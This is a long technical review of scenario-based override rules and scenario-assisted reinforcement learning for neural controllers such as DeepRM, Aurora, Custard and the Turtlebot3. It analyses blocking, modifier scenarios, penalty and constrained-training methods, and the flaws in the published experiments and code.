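Blocking can enforce safety properties by preventing unwanted actions. Katz points out that it can also enforce liveness, because a network that may not repeat its usual action has to take a different one. One use is to make controllers that keep learning after release try new actions occasionally. If a new action turns out well, the learning algorithm will make the controller repeat it. The other use is fairness, such as ensuring that every waiting job eventually gets its turn.

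A scenario can override the network by counting its decisions. In the toy network example, the scenario waits for three y₂ decisions in a row, then blocks y₂ at the fourth. The engine has to take y₁, and the count starts again, so y₂ can never occur more than three times in a row. This guarantee is stronger than liveness because it sets a deadline for y₁.

The alternative, which Katz takes from earlier work on repairing behavioural programs, is to block the action at random with a very low probability. If the probability is p at each decision and the draws are independent, the chance that no block has occurred after N decisions is

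(1 − p)ᴺ,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. A block therefore comes eventually with probability 1. There is no deadline, however. With p = 0.01 the average wait is 100 decisions, but there is a 37% chance of waiting longer than that and a chance of about 0.7% of waiting longer than 500.

Random blocking has the advantage of needing no memory. The counting scenario has eight states for a limit of three, and one built the same way for a limit of ten would have 22. The extra states add little work for a programmer, who would use a counter variable, but a model checker has to explore them in combination with the states of every other scenario.

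Both methods guarantee only that the system will take a different action, which may not be the one the programmer wants when there are more than two. For example, a scheduler could alternate forever between the first two slots while a job waits in the third. A rule against repeating the same action would never apply, because the scheduler never picks the same slot twice in a row. To guarantee that the third job gets its turn, a scenario would have to block every output except y₃ at a moment when that job fits. Katz allows several outputs to be blocked at once, so the method can express this, but the programmer has to work out which blocks produce the wanted event.

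A liveness rule can also do harm. The counter and the random draw block actions without regard to the robot's current situation. If a robot is turning left for the fourth time because there is a wall ahead, a rule that forbids a fourth left turn may send it forward.

### The Custard rule

The second of Katz's real controllers is Custard, the congestion controller, and its rule enforces liveness. Custard may be so conservative that, on a steady link, it holds the same sending rate forever and never detects spare capacity.

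The PreventSteadyState scenario stores one input and the output that followed it, then compares the next nine rounds with them. If any input or output differs, it starts over. If all ten rounds are identical, it waits for one more input and blocks the repeated output, so the network has to choose a different one.

Katz simplified the rule on purpose. It checks whether the inputs repeat and ignores what they are, and he notes that in practice one might want it to apply only when conditions are good as well as steady. There are some other gaps between this code and a rule one could deploy:

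- The comparison is exact. Custard's inputs include measured delays, and with measurement noise ten identical rounds would hardly ever occur on a real link, so the rule needs a tolerance.
- The scenario doesn't compare the eleventh input with the others. If conditions change at that moment, it blocks the old action anyway.
- Blocking "keep the rate" does not mean raising it. If the next-highest score belongs to a lower rate, the sender slows down, and the spare capacity stays undiscovered.

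The scheme also requires a network that scores each output in a list. A controller such as Aurora outputs one real number, so if a scenario blocks the value 0, there is no next-highest score, and a value of 0.0001 would satisfy the block while changing almost nothing. A scenario could block a whole range, such as everything up to 1, but then something other than the network has to choose among the remaining values.

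It is not clear that Custard has the fault PreventSteadyState guards against, and on the best available evidence nobody has observed it. Kazak and colleagues considered a single sender on a link with no losses and constant delay, and searched for any steady state in which the network leaves its rate unchanged and so sees the same state forever. They found none, even when they let the sending and receiving rates differ slightly. Their tool couldn't handle Custard's original activation function, so they retrained the network with ReLU, which means the result is about a close relative of Custard. They also looked only for a state that repeats immediately, and not for longer cycles.

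### Networks with memory

*Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (Katz, 2021) is a longer version of the work. It adds another case study and extends the method to recurrent neural networks, which carry some values over from one evaluation to the next, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

The basic idea of O_DNN suits recurrent networks well. O_DNN requests every output after every input, so it already allows for a network that responds to the same input differently at different times. Rules such as PreventSteadyState need more care. If an ordinary network receives ten identical inputs and always picks the highest-scoring output, it makes the same choice all ten times unless another rule interferes, so PreventSteadyState could skip comparing the outputs. It must compare them for a recurrent network, because the values the network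 carries over can change the output even when the inputs stay the same.

### Is the second choice any good?

When a scenario blocks the network's first choice, the system takes the second choice. Katz gives no evidence that the second choice is good, and there are reasons to doubt that it is.

One reason the network's second choice may be unreliable is the way it was trained. With the training method used for DeepRM, a controller learns how good an action is by taking it. Suppose that in some situation the network gives its first choice a probability of 98% and the other two actions 1.1% and 0.9%. During training it will rarely have taken either of those two in that situation, so their order is based on little experience. If the probabilities were 40%, 35% and 25%, the second choice would deserve more trust.

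The other reason is that whoever wrote the rule judged the first choice to be wrong. A network that gives its highest score to a job that doesn't exist has learned badly for that kind of input, and the same weights produce the second-highest score. Taking the second choice assumes that only the top of the ranking is wrong. The replacement action α in a triple avoids this assumption, because a person picked it for the situation. "Pass" wastes one of the scheduler's time steps but does no other harm.

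Falling back on the ranking is probably more sensible for rules like EnsureJobExists, where the forbidden actions are meaningless and the network has taken the remaining ones many times. It is riskier when the rule exists to avoid an accident and some of the remaining actions are nearly as dangerous as the blocked one. In that case, the programmer should block those too.

Katz does not report the measurements that could settle much of this: DeepRM's average slowdown with the Python check and with EnsureJobExists, Custard's throughput and losses with and without PreventSteadyState, and the time the engine adds to each decision. The 2020 paper does show that the rules can be written as scenarios, and that a programmer who knows the three declarations can read them.

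The paper also gives little evidence on the point that motivated it. Katz objects to what happens when Python patches accumulate, but he adds only one rule to each real controller, and a patch is shorter for a single rule. EnsureJobExists takes about a dozen lines of C++, while DeepRM's designers needed three lines of Python. Only the toy network combines two override rules, and there they can deadlock. This example supports part of his case, because a tool can detect that kind of conflict, but it doesn't show that twenty scenarios are easier to maintain than twenty patches.

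### Would enough rules replace the network?

Katz doesn't believe that override rules will eventually determine every decision and make the network superfluous, even if engineers keep adding rules as they discover faults. He argues that these rules often forbid a particular behaviour and leave the network to rank the remaining options. He recommends keeping both the rules and the network, and improving both for as long as the system is in use.

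This argument is convincing for rules that forbid actions. With jobs in slots 1 and 4, EnsureJobExists blocks the three outputs that would start a job from an empty slot, and leaves the network the important decision of which job to start, if any. If all five slots are full, it blocks nothing. The argument is less convincing for rules that force an action. The toy network has only two actions, so any rule that blocks one determines the output, and a set of such rules covering all inputs would replace the network.

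If the rules for DeepRM left only one option every time, they would amount to a hand-written scheduler. Engineers have written several such schedulers, and DeepRM's network beat the best of them in its designers' simulations. A rule against starting a job that doesn't exist is much easier to write than rules for choosing which of five real jobs should go first.

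## What happened when override scenarios were added to a congestion controller and a robot?

In *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, Adiel Ashrov and Guy Katz tried override scenarios on two learned controllers, Aurora and the Turtlebot3's navigation network, and concluded that the approach is feasible. The work also exposed a limitation of behavioural programming. A scenario receives the network's choice only after the engine has triggered it, which is too late for a rule that depends on that choice. Ashrov and Katz worked around this limitation with proxy events, then proposed a new kind of scenario, the modifier, to remove it.

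The tests of Aurora used a simulator called PCC-DL. The results are mostly plots with few numbers, so they are better evidence that the rules took effect than of how much the rules improved or worsened performance.

A working demonstration shows that the network's inputs reach the scenarios and that the replacement action reaches the sender or the wheels. This is not enough to support Ashrov and Katz's further claim that such rules are powerful enough to ensure the network's safety. Safety also requires that the rules cover every dangerous situation and that the replacement action is safe in each of them. The demonstration also doesn't show that scenarios work better than a simpler guard, such as a few lines of Python after the network.

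### An override changes what the network sees next

These controllers run in a loop, which makes overriding them harder to reason about than a single override would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule holds Aurora's rate at 200 packets per second whenever the network's output would raise it, and that the network outputs 2 in every monitor interval. Without the rule, the rate would grow by 5% each time and reach about 326 after ten intervals. Aurora's inputs are ratios and gradients, so on a steady link with spare capacity they look much the same in each interval. The network will therefore probably keep outputting the same increase, and the rule will have to override it every time.

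This is fairly harmless for Aurora because it outputs a change relative to the current rate. When the rule stops applying, the network continues from 200 instead of jumping to 326.

Overriding the robot is more awkward. If a rule replaces a left turn with a right turn, the robot may face roughly the same way as it did two moves earlier. The network then receives a similar input and outputs another left turn. The rule would have caused the turning on the spot that Corsi's team saw in some of their trained agents. Evaluating an override therefore requires counting how often it intervenes, as well as how often the robot arrives.

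Overrides don't change the network's weights, so it never learns to avoid the actions they block. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead penalises Aurora during training for actions that the scenarios forbid.

### Reacting within the same time step

A rule against turning on the spot shows a limitation of ordinary scenarios. Suppose the robot has just turned left and the path ahead is clear. If the network now picks right, the robot should drive forward instead. If the network picks left or forward, the rule should not change the choice. Suppose the network's scores are 0.5 for right, 0.3 for left and 0.2 for forward.

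An ordinary scenario has two options, and neither works:

- It can block right in advance. The engine then takes left, and the robot keeps turning. Blocking left as well would also override the network when left was its first choice.
- It can wait for right and respond. But by the time the scenario resumes, the engine has triggered the event and the robot has turned. The scenario can affect only the next move.

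The restriction comes from the order of the execution cycle in Katz's design, so more careful rule-writing won't remove it.

The problem is even harder to handle with blocks in Aurora. For example, a rule might halve every increase, so that an output of 2 becomes 1 and the rate rises from 200 to 205 instead of 210. A block can exclude a range of numbers, but it can't compute half of a number it hasn't received.

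### The workaround: proxy events

A proxy event separates the network's decision from the action. In the robot example, the network's choice first triggers an event such as "propose right", which does not move the robot. Scenarios can wait for this event as they would for any other. At the next synchronisation point, a relay scenario requests the real right turn, while the override scenario blocks it and requests forward. If no scenario blocks the turn, the robot turns right.

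This gives the wanted behaviour without any change to the engine, but it has several costs:

- Each decision takes an additional synchronisation point, at which every scenario in the program has to make its declarations again.
- Each action needs two events. The robot's three moves become six events, and DeepRM's eleven actions would become 22.
- Scenarios must not confuse the two. One that counts left turns has to wait for the real turn, because another rule may have stopped the proposed one.
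- Katz's convention that only O_DNN may request outputs no longer holds, since the override scenario now requests a move itself. Any faulty scenario could do the same when the network has proposed nothing.

Two overrides may also react to the same proposal. If both block the right turn, and one requests forward while the other requests left, the engine's selection strategy decides between them. *On Augmenting Scenario-Based Modeling with Generative AI* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which, after each tick of a clock, one scenario requests a short beep, another requests a long one, and exactly one beep follows. If the engine always prefers the short beep, the long one never sounds. In the same way, an override could never take effect even though its code is correct.

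### Modifier scenarios

A modifier scenario acts between the network's decision and the triggering of the event. The idea fits into the notation for ordinary scenarios with one additional function. Let A be the set of enabled events, and let e be the event that the engine would pick from A. In an ordinary program the engine triggers e. With a modifier in state q, it triggers

e′ = f(q, e, A)

instead. All the scenarios then move according to e′, as if the engine had picked it in the first place. For most inputs f simply returns e. In the robot example, the modifier's state records that the last move was a left turn and that the path is clear. In that state, f turns right into forward and leaves the other two moves as they are.

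The three methods handle the same decision as follows, starting just after the input has arrived:

| | Block in advance | Proxy event | Modifier scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's choice | Hidden from the rule | Triggered as "propose right" | Passed to the modifier as right |
| What the rule does | Blocks right | Blocks right, requests forward | Replaces right with forward |
| Move the robot makes | Left | Forward | Forward |
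| Synchronisation points | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A modifier can also check the condition Q from Katz's override triple, as long as the engine passes it the network's scores along with the chosen event. For Aurora, f would return half the proposed number.

### Who prevails when two modifiers disagree?

The order of replacements can matter, unlike the order of blocks, which combine by union. Suppose the robot has a second modifier that changes forward to left when the target is to the left. The robot has just turned left, the path is clear, the target is to the left, and the network picks right. If the original modifier acts first, it changes right to forward, and the second modifier then changes forward to left. If the second modifier acts first, it has nothing to change, so the original modifier changes right to forward and the robot drives forward.

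Two Python checks on DeepRM had the same problem, which was one of Katz's reasons for moving to scenarios. A program with several modifiers therefore needs a policy for handling conflicts between them. It could fix their order. It could also allow only one modifier and put all the replacements there, but this loses the separation between rules that makes scenarios attractive. A third policy would give every modifier the network's original choice and stop with an error if their outputs differ, which is closest to how conflicting blocks behave.

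If f must return an event from A, the program keeps most of its guarantees. The modifier cannot trigger an event that another scenario blocks, and it cannot cause a deadlock at the point where it acts, because it acts only when there is an enabled event to return. Safety proofs still hold because the model checker treats the network as a black box and explores every enabled output, including whichever one the modifier returns. Liveness proofs may not hold, since a modifier could keep diverting the program from an event that must eventually occur.

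These guarantees no longer hold if a modifier can introduce an event that no scenario requested. Such a modifier could make the robot stop, which would be a sensible response to many dangers but isn't one of its network's outputs. But it might also trigger an event that another scenario blocks, unless the engine checks the replacement against the blocks again.

### Do the analysis tools still work?

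An existing checker can confirm that a restricted modifier does no harm, but not that it prevents the behaviour it was added to prevent. A checker that doesn't account for f would report that the robot may turn right immediately after turning left, because right is among the enabled events. To prove that this can't happen, the checker has to apply f to every move the network could output. Under f, right and forward both become forward, and left stays left, so the robot never makes the unwanted turn. This check doesn't require any information about the network's weights.

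Someone would have to build the replacement step into the tools. BPpy's symbolic model checker, which Yaacov and colleagues describe, translates each scenario into a separate module with a variable for its state and a true-or-false variable for each event it may request or block. A main module then acts as the engine and applies the ordinary selection rule, without replacement. Adding replacement would mostly mean changing the main module, and the modules for ordinary scenarios could stay as they are.

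### Later work changed the blocks instead

Modifier scenarios don't seem to have been widely adopted, even by the researchers closest to them. A year later, Harel and colleagues defined scenarios using only requests, waiting and blocks. In *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*, Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues (2025) name two main variants of behavioural programming, classical and context-oriented. Katz co-wrote both papers.

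He also took part in a later extension that addresses a related problem differently. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) used language models to help write scenarios that play Connect4, a game in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Some scenarios blocked a move because it could let the opponent set up a double threat later. Occasionally the same move would have won the game, but it stayed blocked because ordinary blocks always take precedence.

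The language model suggested the solution, which was to attach a priority to each requested and each blocked event. A request can override a *soft* block if it has a higher priority, but no request can override a *hard* block. The engine then picks the remaining event with the highest request priority. In the Connect4 program, a winning move has priority 20,000 and a move that stops an opponent's threat has 19,900. If another scenario soft-blocks the winning slot at 19,800, the agent still plays there and wins. If the slot is hard-blocked because the column is full, the agent stops the threat instead.

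After changing the selection rule, Berzack and Katz could still use BPpy's explicit model checker, which goes through a program's states one by one. The full game was too large for it, so they fixed the opening moves in six different ways and proved that the agent wins from each opening, whatever its opponent does. Existing tools can therefore still verify some programs with a changed selection rule, although priorities are a smaller change than modifiers.

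The agent also won all its games against three online opponents. These wins are little evidence of what the priorities contributed, because the agent was not compared with one that lacked them. The agent and two of the opponents always play the same way, so repeated games against either of those two were identical. The agent also moved first every time, and the first player in Connect4 can always win with perfect play.

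The Connect4 agent contains no neural network, but soft blocks could express some override rules that ordinary blocks cannot. Suppose O_DNN requested each output with the network's score as its priority. A soft block on y₁ at priority 10 would then stop the system from taking y₁ unless y₁'s score was above 10. With scores of 12 for y₁ and 3 for y₂, the system would take y₁, and with scores of 8 and 3, it would take y₂. Soft blocks could not express the robot's rule against turning on the spot in this way, because that rule depends on which of the three scores is highest, and no fixed priority captures that.

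Priorities also make scenarios less independent. Anyone who adds a soft block must choose its priority, and the right value depends on the priorities in all the other scenarios. Berzack and Katz kept their priorities in one central list. A hard block avoids this choice for a rule that must never be overridden, such as a ban on driving into a wall.

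## Can scenarios teach a controller to obey during training?

An override doesn't change the network's weights, so the rule has to correct the same choice repeatedly. Scenarios can instead influence the weights during training. A scenario can mark an action as forbidden, and the training algorithm can penalise the agent for taking it, so that the agent learns to do something else.

Researchers have tried two ways of penalising violations during training. One adds a fixed penalty to the reward. The other limits how often the agent may break each rule, and adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within the limit. Fixed penalties made violations much rarer in Aurora, as did limits for the Turtlebot3. But the trained network can still take a forbidden action, and some rules depend on past actions that are not in the network's input.

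### Running a behavioural program beside the training

In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Raz Yerushalmi and five colleagues match each kind of action with an event in a behavioural program. For Aurora, the events are IncreaseRate, DecreaseRate and KeepRate. The program runs alongside training, and its scenarios follow the agent's behaviour by waiting for these events.

An ordinary behavioural program stops when no event is enabled. Here it has to wait for the agent, so Yerushalmi's team made the engine run in *super-steps*. In each super-step, the engine selects enabled events until none are left, then waits for the agent's next action. It checks whether any scenario blocks the matching event, but passes the event to the scenarios even if it is blocked. The next super-step then begins.

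Super-steps let scenarios exchange their own events between two of the agent's actions. For example, one scenario could count rate increases and request an event called HOGGING after too many. Another could wait for HOGGING and then block IncreaseRate. Both would finish before the agent acted again. If a scenario always had an unblocked request open, such as the "idle" request in Harel and Katz's door lock, the super-step would never end and training would hang.

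Blocking is weaker here than in an override program, because the engine does not stop a blocked action. When Aurora raises its rate despite a block, the simulated link responds as usual and only the reward changes. The agent still receives a state and a reward at each step, so its side of the training loop stays the same, which made the method easy to build. Yerushalmi's team connected BPpy to AI-Gym, a Python framework for training agents, by changing the function that returns the reward.

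### The price of a blocked action

At each step the environment computes its ordinary reward, R̃. If no scenario blocks the action, the agent receives R̃. Otherwise it receives

R = α · R̃ − Δ,

where α is a constant between −1 and 1 and Δ is a constant of zero or more. Suppose the ordinary reward is 3 and Δ is 4.5. With α = 1, the agent keeps its ordinary reward and pays the penalty on top, which leaves −1.5. With α = 0, it receives −4.5 however well the step went. With α = −1, the ordinary reward counts against it and the result is −7.5.

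Training then proceeds as usual. A forbidden action now tends to bring a below-average return, so the update makes it less likely. The penalty, slightly discounted, also lowers the returns of the actions just before the forbidden one, so they become less likely too.

For Aurora, Yerushalmi's team chose α = 0 and Δ = −4.5, although their own definition doesn't allow a negative Δ. The formula subtracts Δ, so this value would give the agent a bonus of 4.5 for breaking the rule. The agent learned to keep the rule, so the code presumably adds Δ instead, which gives a blocked action a reward of −4.5. The team found this value by trial and error. The agent ignored the rule with values between −2 and 0, and had trouble learning its main task with values of −10 or lower.

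The effect of these penalties depends on their size relative to the ordinary reward. Under the formula that Jay and colleagues published for Aurora, 200 packets per second earn 2,000 points before deductions for latency and loss. On that scale the difference between −2 and −10 would be negligible, so the training code must be using much smaller rewards. Anyone who copies the penalty to another controller, or rescales the reward, has to search for a suitable value again.

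Setting α to 0 can also make the rule punish a reckless increase less than the ordinary reward would. If an increase causes such heavy losses that the ordinary reward would have been −6, the controller receives −4.5 instead.

The formula also gives an action the same penalty whether one scenario blocks it or several, and whether the violation is trivial or serious. The team wanted later versions to distinguish slightly undesirable actions from extremely undesirable ones, and to reward good actions as well as penalise bad ones.

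### Fewer runs of three increases

The rule for Aurora was about fairness, because a sender that keeps raising its rate can crowd out others on the same link. Yerushalmi's team wrote a single scenario to discourage three rate increases in a row. They then compared an agent trained with the scenario to one trained without it, keeping all other settings equal.

| | Original training | With the scenario |
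|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode of 400 steps | 35–45 | 1–2 |
| Share of steps | 9–11% | 0.34% |
| Epochs until the policy was good | about 3,000 | about 40,000 |
| Final reward | similar | similar |

The scenario cut violations by a factor of roughly 30, but training took about 13 times as long. The second agent probably spent most of the extra time learning to get a high reward under the rule, rather than learning the rule itself. A straight line fitted to its violations starts at about 2.2 per episode and hardly falls, so most of the drop must have come early.

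The figure of 9–11% may not be evidence of a greedy sender. If a sender tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to raise or lower its rate, 12.5% of its steps (½ · ½ · ½) would, on average, be increases that follow two other increases. If the count includes every such step, the original agent was a little below that level. The counts also come from training, when the agent varies its actions to explore, so many of the runs of increases may have been accidental.

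Yerushalmi's team call their paper a work in progress, and the experiment is small. They do not report repeating it with different random seeds, which can change reinforcement learning results a lot. A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, but the 13-fold delay could easily be larger or smaller in another run.

### Does the scenario block the third increase or the fourth?

The text describes a scenario that blocks IncreaseRate after two increases in a row, so that the agent is penalized for a third. The printed code blocks it only after three. The code keeps a counter that starts at 0. After each increase, it checks whether the counter equals k − 1, which is 2 because k is 3. If so, it blocks further increases, and if not, it adds 1 to the counter. Any other action resets the counter to 0 and lifts the block.

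| Increase in a row | Counter beforehand | What the code does next | Penalty by the text | Penalty by the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | sets the counter to 1 | no | no |
| Second | 1 | sets the counter to 2 | no | no |
| Third | 2 | blocks IncreaseRate | yes | no |
| Fourth | 2 | keeps the block | yes | yes |

The code therefore allows three increases and penalises the fourth. This mistake is easy to make and easy to fix, either by comparing the counter with k − 2 or by adding 1 before the comparison, but it makes the 0.34% ambiguous. If the team trained with the code as printed and counted violations by its blocks, they measured runs of four or more. If they counted runs of three separately, the agent learned to avoid a third increase that was not directly penalised, perhaps because it often led to a fourth.

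Mistakes of this kind are harder to notice when a rule is used in training than when it is used as an override. A programmer who tests an override and sees the sender raise its rate a third time can look for the bug in the rule. After training, a third increase could come from a faulty rule, a weak penalty or an unfinished training run.

### Is the agent a fairer sender?

The experiment measured how often Aurora broke the rule, not how much bandwidth it left to other senders. The rule is only a rough stand-in for fairness.

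A sender can obey the rule against three increases in a row and still grow almost as fast. Starting from 200 packets per second, three outputs of 2 raise the rate by 5% each time, to about 231.5. If the agent instead outputs 3 twice and then −0.01, the rate rises by 7.5% twice, falls very slightly, and ends at about 231. The other senders are no better off. A penalty encourages this behaviour because training favours the policy with the most reward, and the small dip barely reduces the reward.

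The rule can also forbid harmless behaviour, such as three increases in a row on an idle link, which take no bandwidth from other senders. The scenario cannot make an exception for idle links, because in this version the scenarios receive the agent's actions but not the state of the environment. Testing whether the agent had become fairer would require running it on a link with a competing sender and comparing their throughput.

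A journal version, *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Based Modeling* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2023), followed a year later. It again uses congestion control as the case study, but presents the method as a way to make an agent adhere to several constraints, whereas the first study tried one. Having several constraints makes the penalties harder to choose, since each new rule can upset the balance between the penalties and the main reward.

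### From a fixed penalty to a limit

Corsi and colleagues remove that choice by keeping the violations out of the reward altogether. For each rule k they define a cost, cₖ, which is 1 if the scenario for that rule blocks the agent's action and 0 if it does not. Adding up cₖ over an episode gives the number of times the agent broke the rule. The designer sets a limit dₖ, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected reward J_R among those that satisfy

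J_Cₖ ≤ dₖ for every rule k,

where J_Cₖ is the expected number of violations per episode.

PPO, the algorithm used to train the network, can maximise a quantity but cannot handle side conditions like these. A standard remedy, which goes by the name of Lagrangian PPO, is to combine everything into one quantity:

L = J_R − Σₖ λₖ (J_Cₖ − dₖ).

Each λₖ is a *multiplier*, and one can think of it as the current price of breaking rule k. The algorithm alternates between two adjustments. It changes the network's weights to make L larger, which means earning more reward and committing fewer violations at the current prices. It then changes each price in proportion to J_Cₖ − dₖ. The price goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and comes down, though never below zero, while the agent is under it. (The paper prints the formula with the policy minimising L and the prices maximising it, which would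 train the robot to avoid reward. The update rules that follow have the right signs.)

For example, suppose the limit is one violation per episode, the agent averages 13, and the penalty's step size is 0.001. The penalty per violation rises by 0.001 · (13 − 1) = 0.012 at the first update. After ten such updates it reaches 0.12, and the agent begins to avoid violations. If the agent later averages half a violation per episode, the penalty falls by 0.0005 at each update.

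If λ stayed constant, this would be the same as a fixed penalty with α = 1 and Δ = λ. With a limit, the designer no longer has to guess the size of the penalty. Engineers can also discuss a limit such as "at most one violation per episode" much more easily than a penalty such as "Δ = −4.5".

### Why the standard method needed repairs

When Corsi and colleagues trained the Turtlebot3 this way, training was unstable and tended to reduce the costs at the expense of the reward. One possible reason is that all three of the robot's rules concern turning. A robot that only drives forward breaks none of them, so its costs are zero even though it will usually hit something.

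At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random and breaks the rules constantly. The prices therefore climb before the agent has learned how to reach a target. Once they are high enough, driving straight into a wall is better than a clumsy attempt to steer around it, and the agent stops trying to steer. The team made several changes to prevent this:

- **A reward multiplier.** They multiply the reward by a factor α of its own, at least as large as the sum of all the λₖ. This keeps the costs from drowning out the reward. (It has nothing to do with the α in the penalty formula.)
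- **Normalisation.** The prices and the reward multiplier always add up to 1, and the prices together may not exceed ½. Without a bound, a price could grow very large early in training.
- **A delayed start.** All prices begin at zero, and the algorithm updates them only when the agent has succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes. The agent therefore learns to reach the target first and to behave well afterwards.
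- **Slower price changes.** The step size for the prices is a tenth of the step size for the policy, so the agent has time to respond to one price before the next arrives.

The printed formula for the normalisation does not quite match this description. It is

λₖ = λ̃ₖ / (2 Σⱼ λ̃ⱼ),  α = 1 − Σₖ λₖ,

where λ̃ₖ is the price before normalisation. The prices it produces always add up to exactly ½. With a single rule, λ would be ½ and α would be ½ at every update, no matter how often the agent broke the rule, and the method would amount to a fixed penalty of 1. The formula also divides by zero at the start, when all the prices are zero. Presumably the code applies it only when the prices add up to more than ½, which fits the team's remark that they clip the values.

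The cap limits how strongly the algorithm can discourage violations. The agent responds to the ratio of each rule's penalty multiplier to the reward multiplier, and with the cap these ratios cannot add up to more than ½ ÷ ½ = 1. The penalty for a violation therefore never exceeds 1, which is the reward the robot earns for reaching the target. The standard method keeps raising the penalty multiplier for as long as the agent exceeds its limit, whereas the modified method stops at the cap and has no other way to make the agent obey if the penalty is still too small.

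### Three rules for the Turtlebot3

The rules target the three foolish habits that the team had seen in robots trained on the ordinary reward. Each has its own scenario:

| Rule | What the scenario blocks | Violations per episode without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid back-and-forth rotation | After a left turn, right turns until the robot moves forward, and vice versa | about 13 |
| Avoid turns larger than 180° | Further turns in the same direction after a long series of them | about 3 |
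| Avoid turning when clear | Both turns, when the target is straight ahead and nothing is in the way | about 17 |

The rule against turning when clear depends on what is in front of the robot. It would have been impossible in the Aurora experiment, where scenarios had access only to actions. Here the events carry data, and the scenario reads the forward distance measurement and the target's direction.

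The code for the 180° rule lets the robot turn more than 180°. Each turn rotates the robot by 30°, so six turns make 180° and the seventh exceeds it. As in the Aurora scenario, the code compares a counter with k − 1, here with k = 7, but it also doesn't count the first turn in each series. When traced by hand, the code blocks only after eight turns, or 240°, and the ninth is the first that counts as a violation.

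A subtler problem is that the back-and-forth scenario can overcount violations in training, where blocked actions still happen. After a left turn, the printed code adds "right" to its list of blocked events. If the agent turns right anyway, the code adds "left" without removing "right", and both stay on the list until the robot moves forward. A robot that turns left once and then right three times has reversed direction once, but the program counts three violations. This could not happen in an override program, because the engine would have stopped the first right turn. Scenarios written for blocking may need review before they are used for training, since the program can reach states that blocking would have ruled out.

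If the team counted violations with the same code, the baseline of 13 per episode overstates how often the robot changed direction. The comparison between the two kinds of training is still fair if the team counted violations the same way for both.

### What the robot learned

Corsi and colleagues trained agents from more than 100 random seeds per algorithm, so their results are much stronger evidence than the Aurora experiment. The training curves in the 2025 revision, *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2025), cover 50,000 episodes.

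With all three rules active, each kind of violation fell almost to zero. The success rate, meaning the share of episodes in which the robot reached its target without a collision, settled at about 95%, against 87% for ordinary PPO. It was also about 95% with only the back-and-forth rule active. The team then ran trained networks on a real Turtlebot3 and found that it behaved much as the simulated robot had, though they give no numbers.

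The higher success rate makes it implausible that violations per episode fell because the agent crashed earlier and had less time to break rules. It is also surprising, because a constraint only removes options, so the best policy under a constraint can never earn more reward than the best policy without one. The rules must therefore have helped training find better policies than it usually found without them. This is plausible, since the ordinary reward deducts only 0.001 for a pointless turn, and the rules make that penalty noticeably larger.

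Scenarios may raise the average agent's success rate more than the best agent's. The team also mention agents trained on the ordinary reward that succeeded about 95% of the time, so a designer who trained many agents and kept the best one might see little improvement in success. The designer would still see better behaviour, because those agents had the same three bad habits.

The team describes the resulting policies as safe, but the results are weaker evidence of safety than that wording suggests. None of the three rules involves obstacles, except as a condition for not turning, and collision avoidance still depended on the ordinary reward. The rules mainly made the robot more efficient and predictable, and the fall in failures was an added benefit.

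### Would a well-chosen penalty have done as well?

The team also trained the robot with fixed penalties, as Yerushalmi's team had done for Aurora. The comparison in the 2022 paper is hard to interpret because the plot of success rates uses a penalty of 1.0 and the plot of violations uses 0.05. Each plot therefore shows the fixed penalty at a value poorly suited to that measure.

The 2025 version makes a fairer comparison because it reports success and violations of two of the rules for the same three penalties, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot succeeded about as often as with the constrained method but kept breaking the rules. With 1.0 or more, it rarely broke them but often failed to reach the target. The constrained method broke them about as rarely as the higher penalties did.

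The reward totals help to explain the failure at 1.0. Apart from the reward for progress along the way, a robot that reaches the target with three violations scores 1 − 3 = −2, while one that drives straight into a wall scores −1. A beginner that cannot yet steer without breaking rules therefore does better by crashing. With a penalty of 0.1, crashing would be better only after more than 20 violations. The constrained method's penalty can also reach 1 per violation, but it starts at zero and rises slowly, and only after the agent has learned to reach the target.

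So the timing of the penalty may matter as much as its size. Nobody seems to have tried the intermediate method, a fixed penalty that starts only when the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The experiments also left out penalties between 0.1 and 1.0, such as 0.3, which might have been a good compromise. They show that a badly chosen penalty does harm and that the constrained method avoids the search for a good one, but they don't rule out that a good one exists.

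The constrained method also has settings to choose, including the limits, the 60% threshold, the cap of ½ and the slower step size. Corsi's team argue that it still needs less tuning, because each rule has its own limit and the algorithm finds the penalty weights. With fixed penalties, adding a scenario may mean readjusting the penalties for all the others. The argument is convincing in principle, but they tested it with at most three rules and leave larger sets to future work.

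The 2022 paper also compares the modified algorithm with unmodified Lagrangian PPO, which reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate. The changes clearly helped together, but Corsi and colleagues did not test them individually. The delayed start looks like the most direct remedy for an agent that stops steering, and it may account for most of the improvement, but this is a guess.

### Why a trained controller can still disobey

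Both methods teach the network to avoid forbidden actions on average in the situations that training produces, but neither makes those actions impossible. After training, no engine checks the network's choices unless someone also uses the scenarios as overrides.

A limit on the average number of violations still allows many of them. With a limit of 0.1 per episode, a robot can break the rule about a thousand times in 10,000 episodes. The average also doesn't show how the violations are spread. They might come one at a time, or a hundred at once in the rare episodes when the robot enters a certain kind of corridor.

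Corsi and colleagues consider it almost impossible to train a policy whose cost is truly zero, even if the limit is set to zero. In the 2025 version they describe the cost as a budget and aim to keep the probability of a violation within it. An agent that committed no violations in its last thousand training episodes may still break the rules in other situations. A different arrangement of walls produces distance readings that the network has never received, and its training gives no particular reason to expect it to obey the rules there. A formal check of the team's own networks found inputs on which some of those trained with the rules still broke them.

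Rules about rare events are especially hard to teach this way. The robot broke the rule against turning when clear about 17 times per episode, so the agent had plenty of examples to learn from. If a dangerous action occurs once in 10,000 episodes, its cost is almost always zero, and the agent receives almost no information about it. Corsi and colleagues list rarely violated constraints among the possible weak points of their method, and many safety rules are of this kind. An override avoids this problem because it works the first time the situation comes up.

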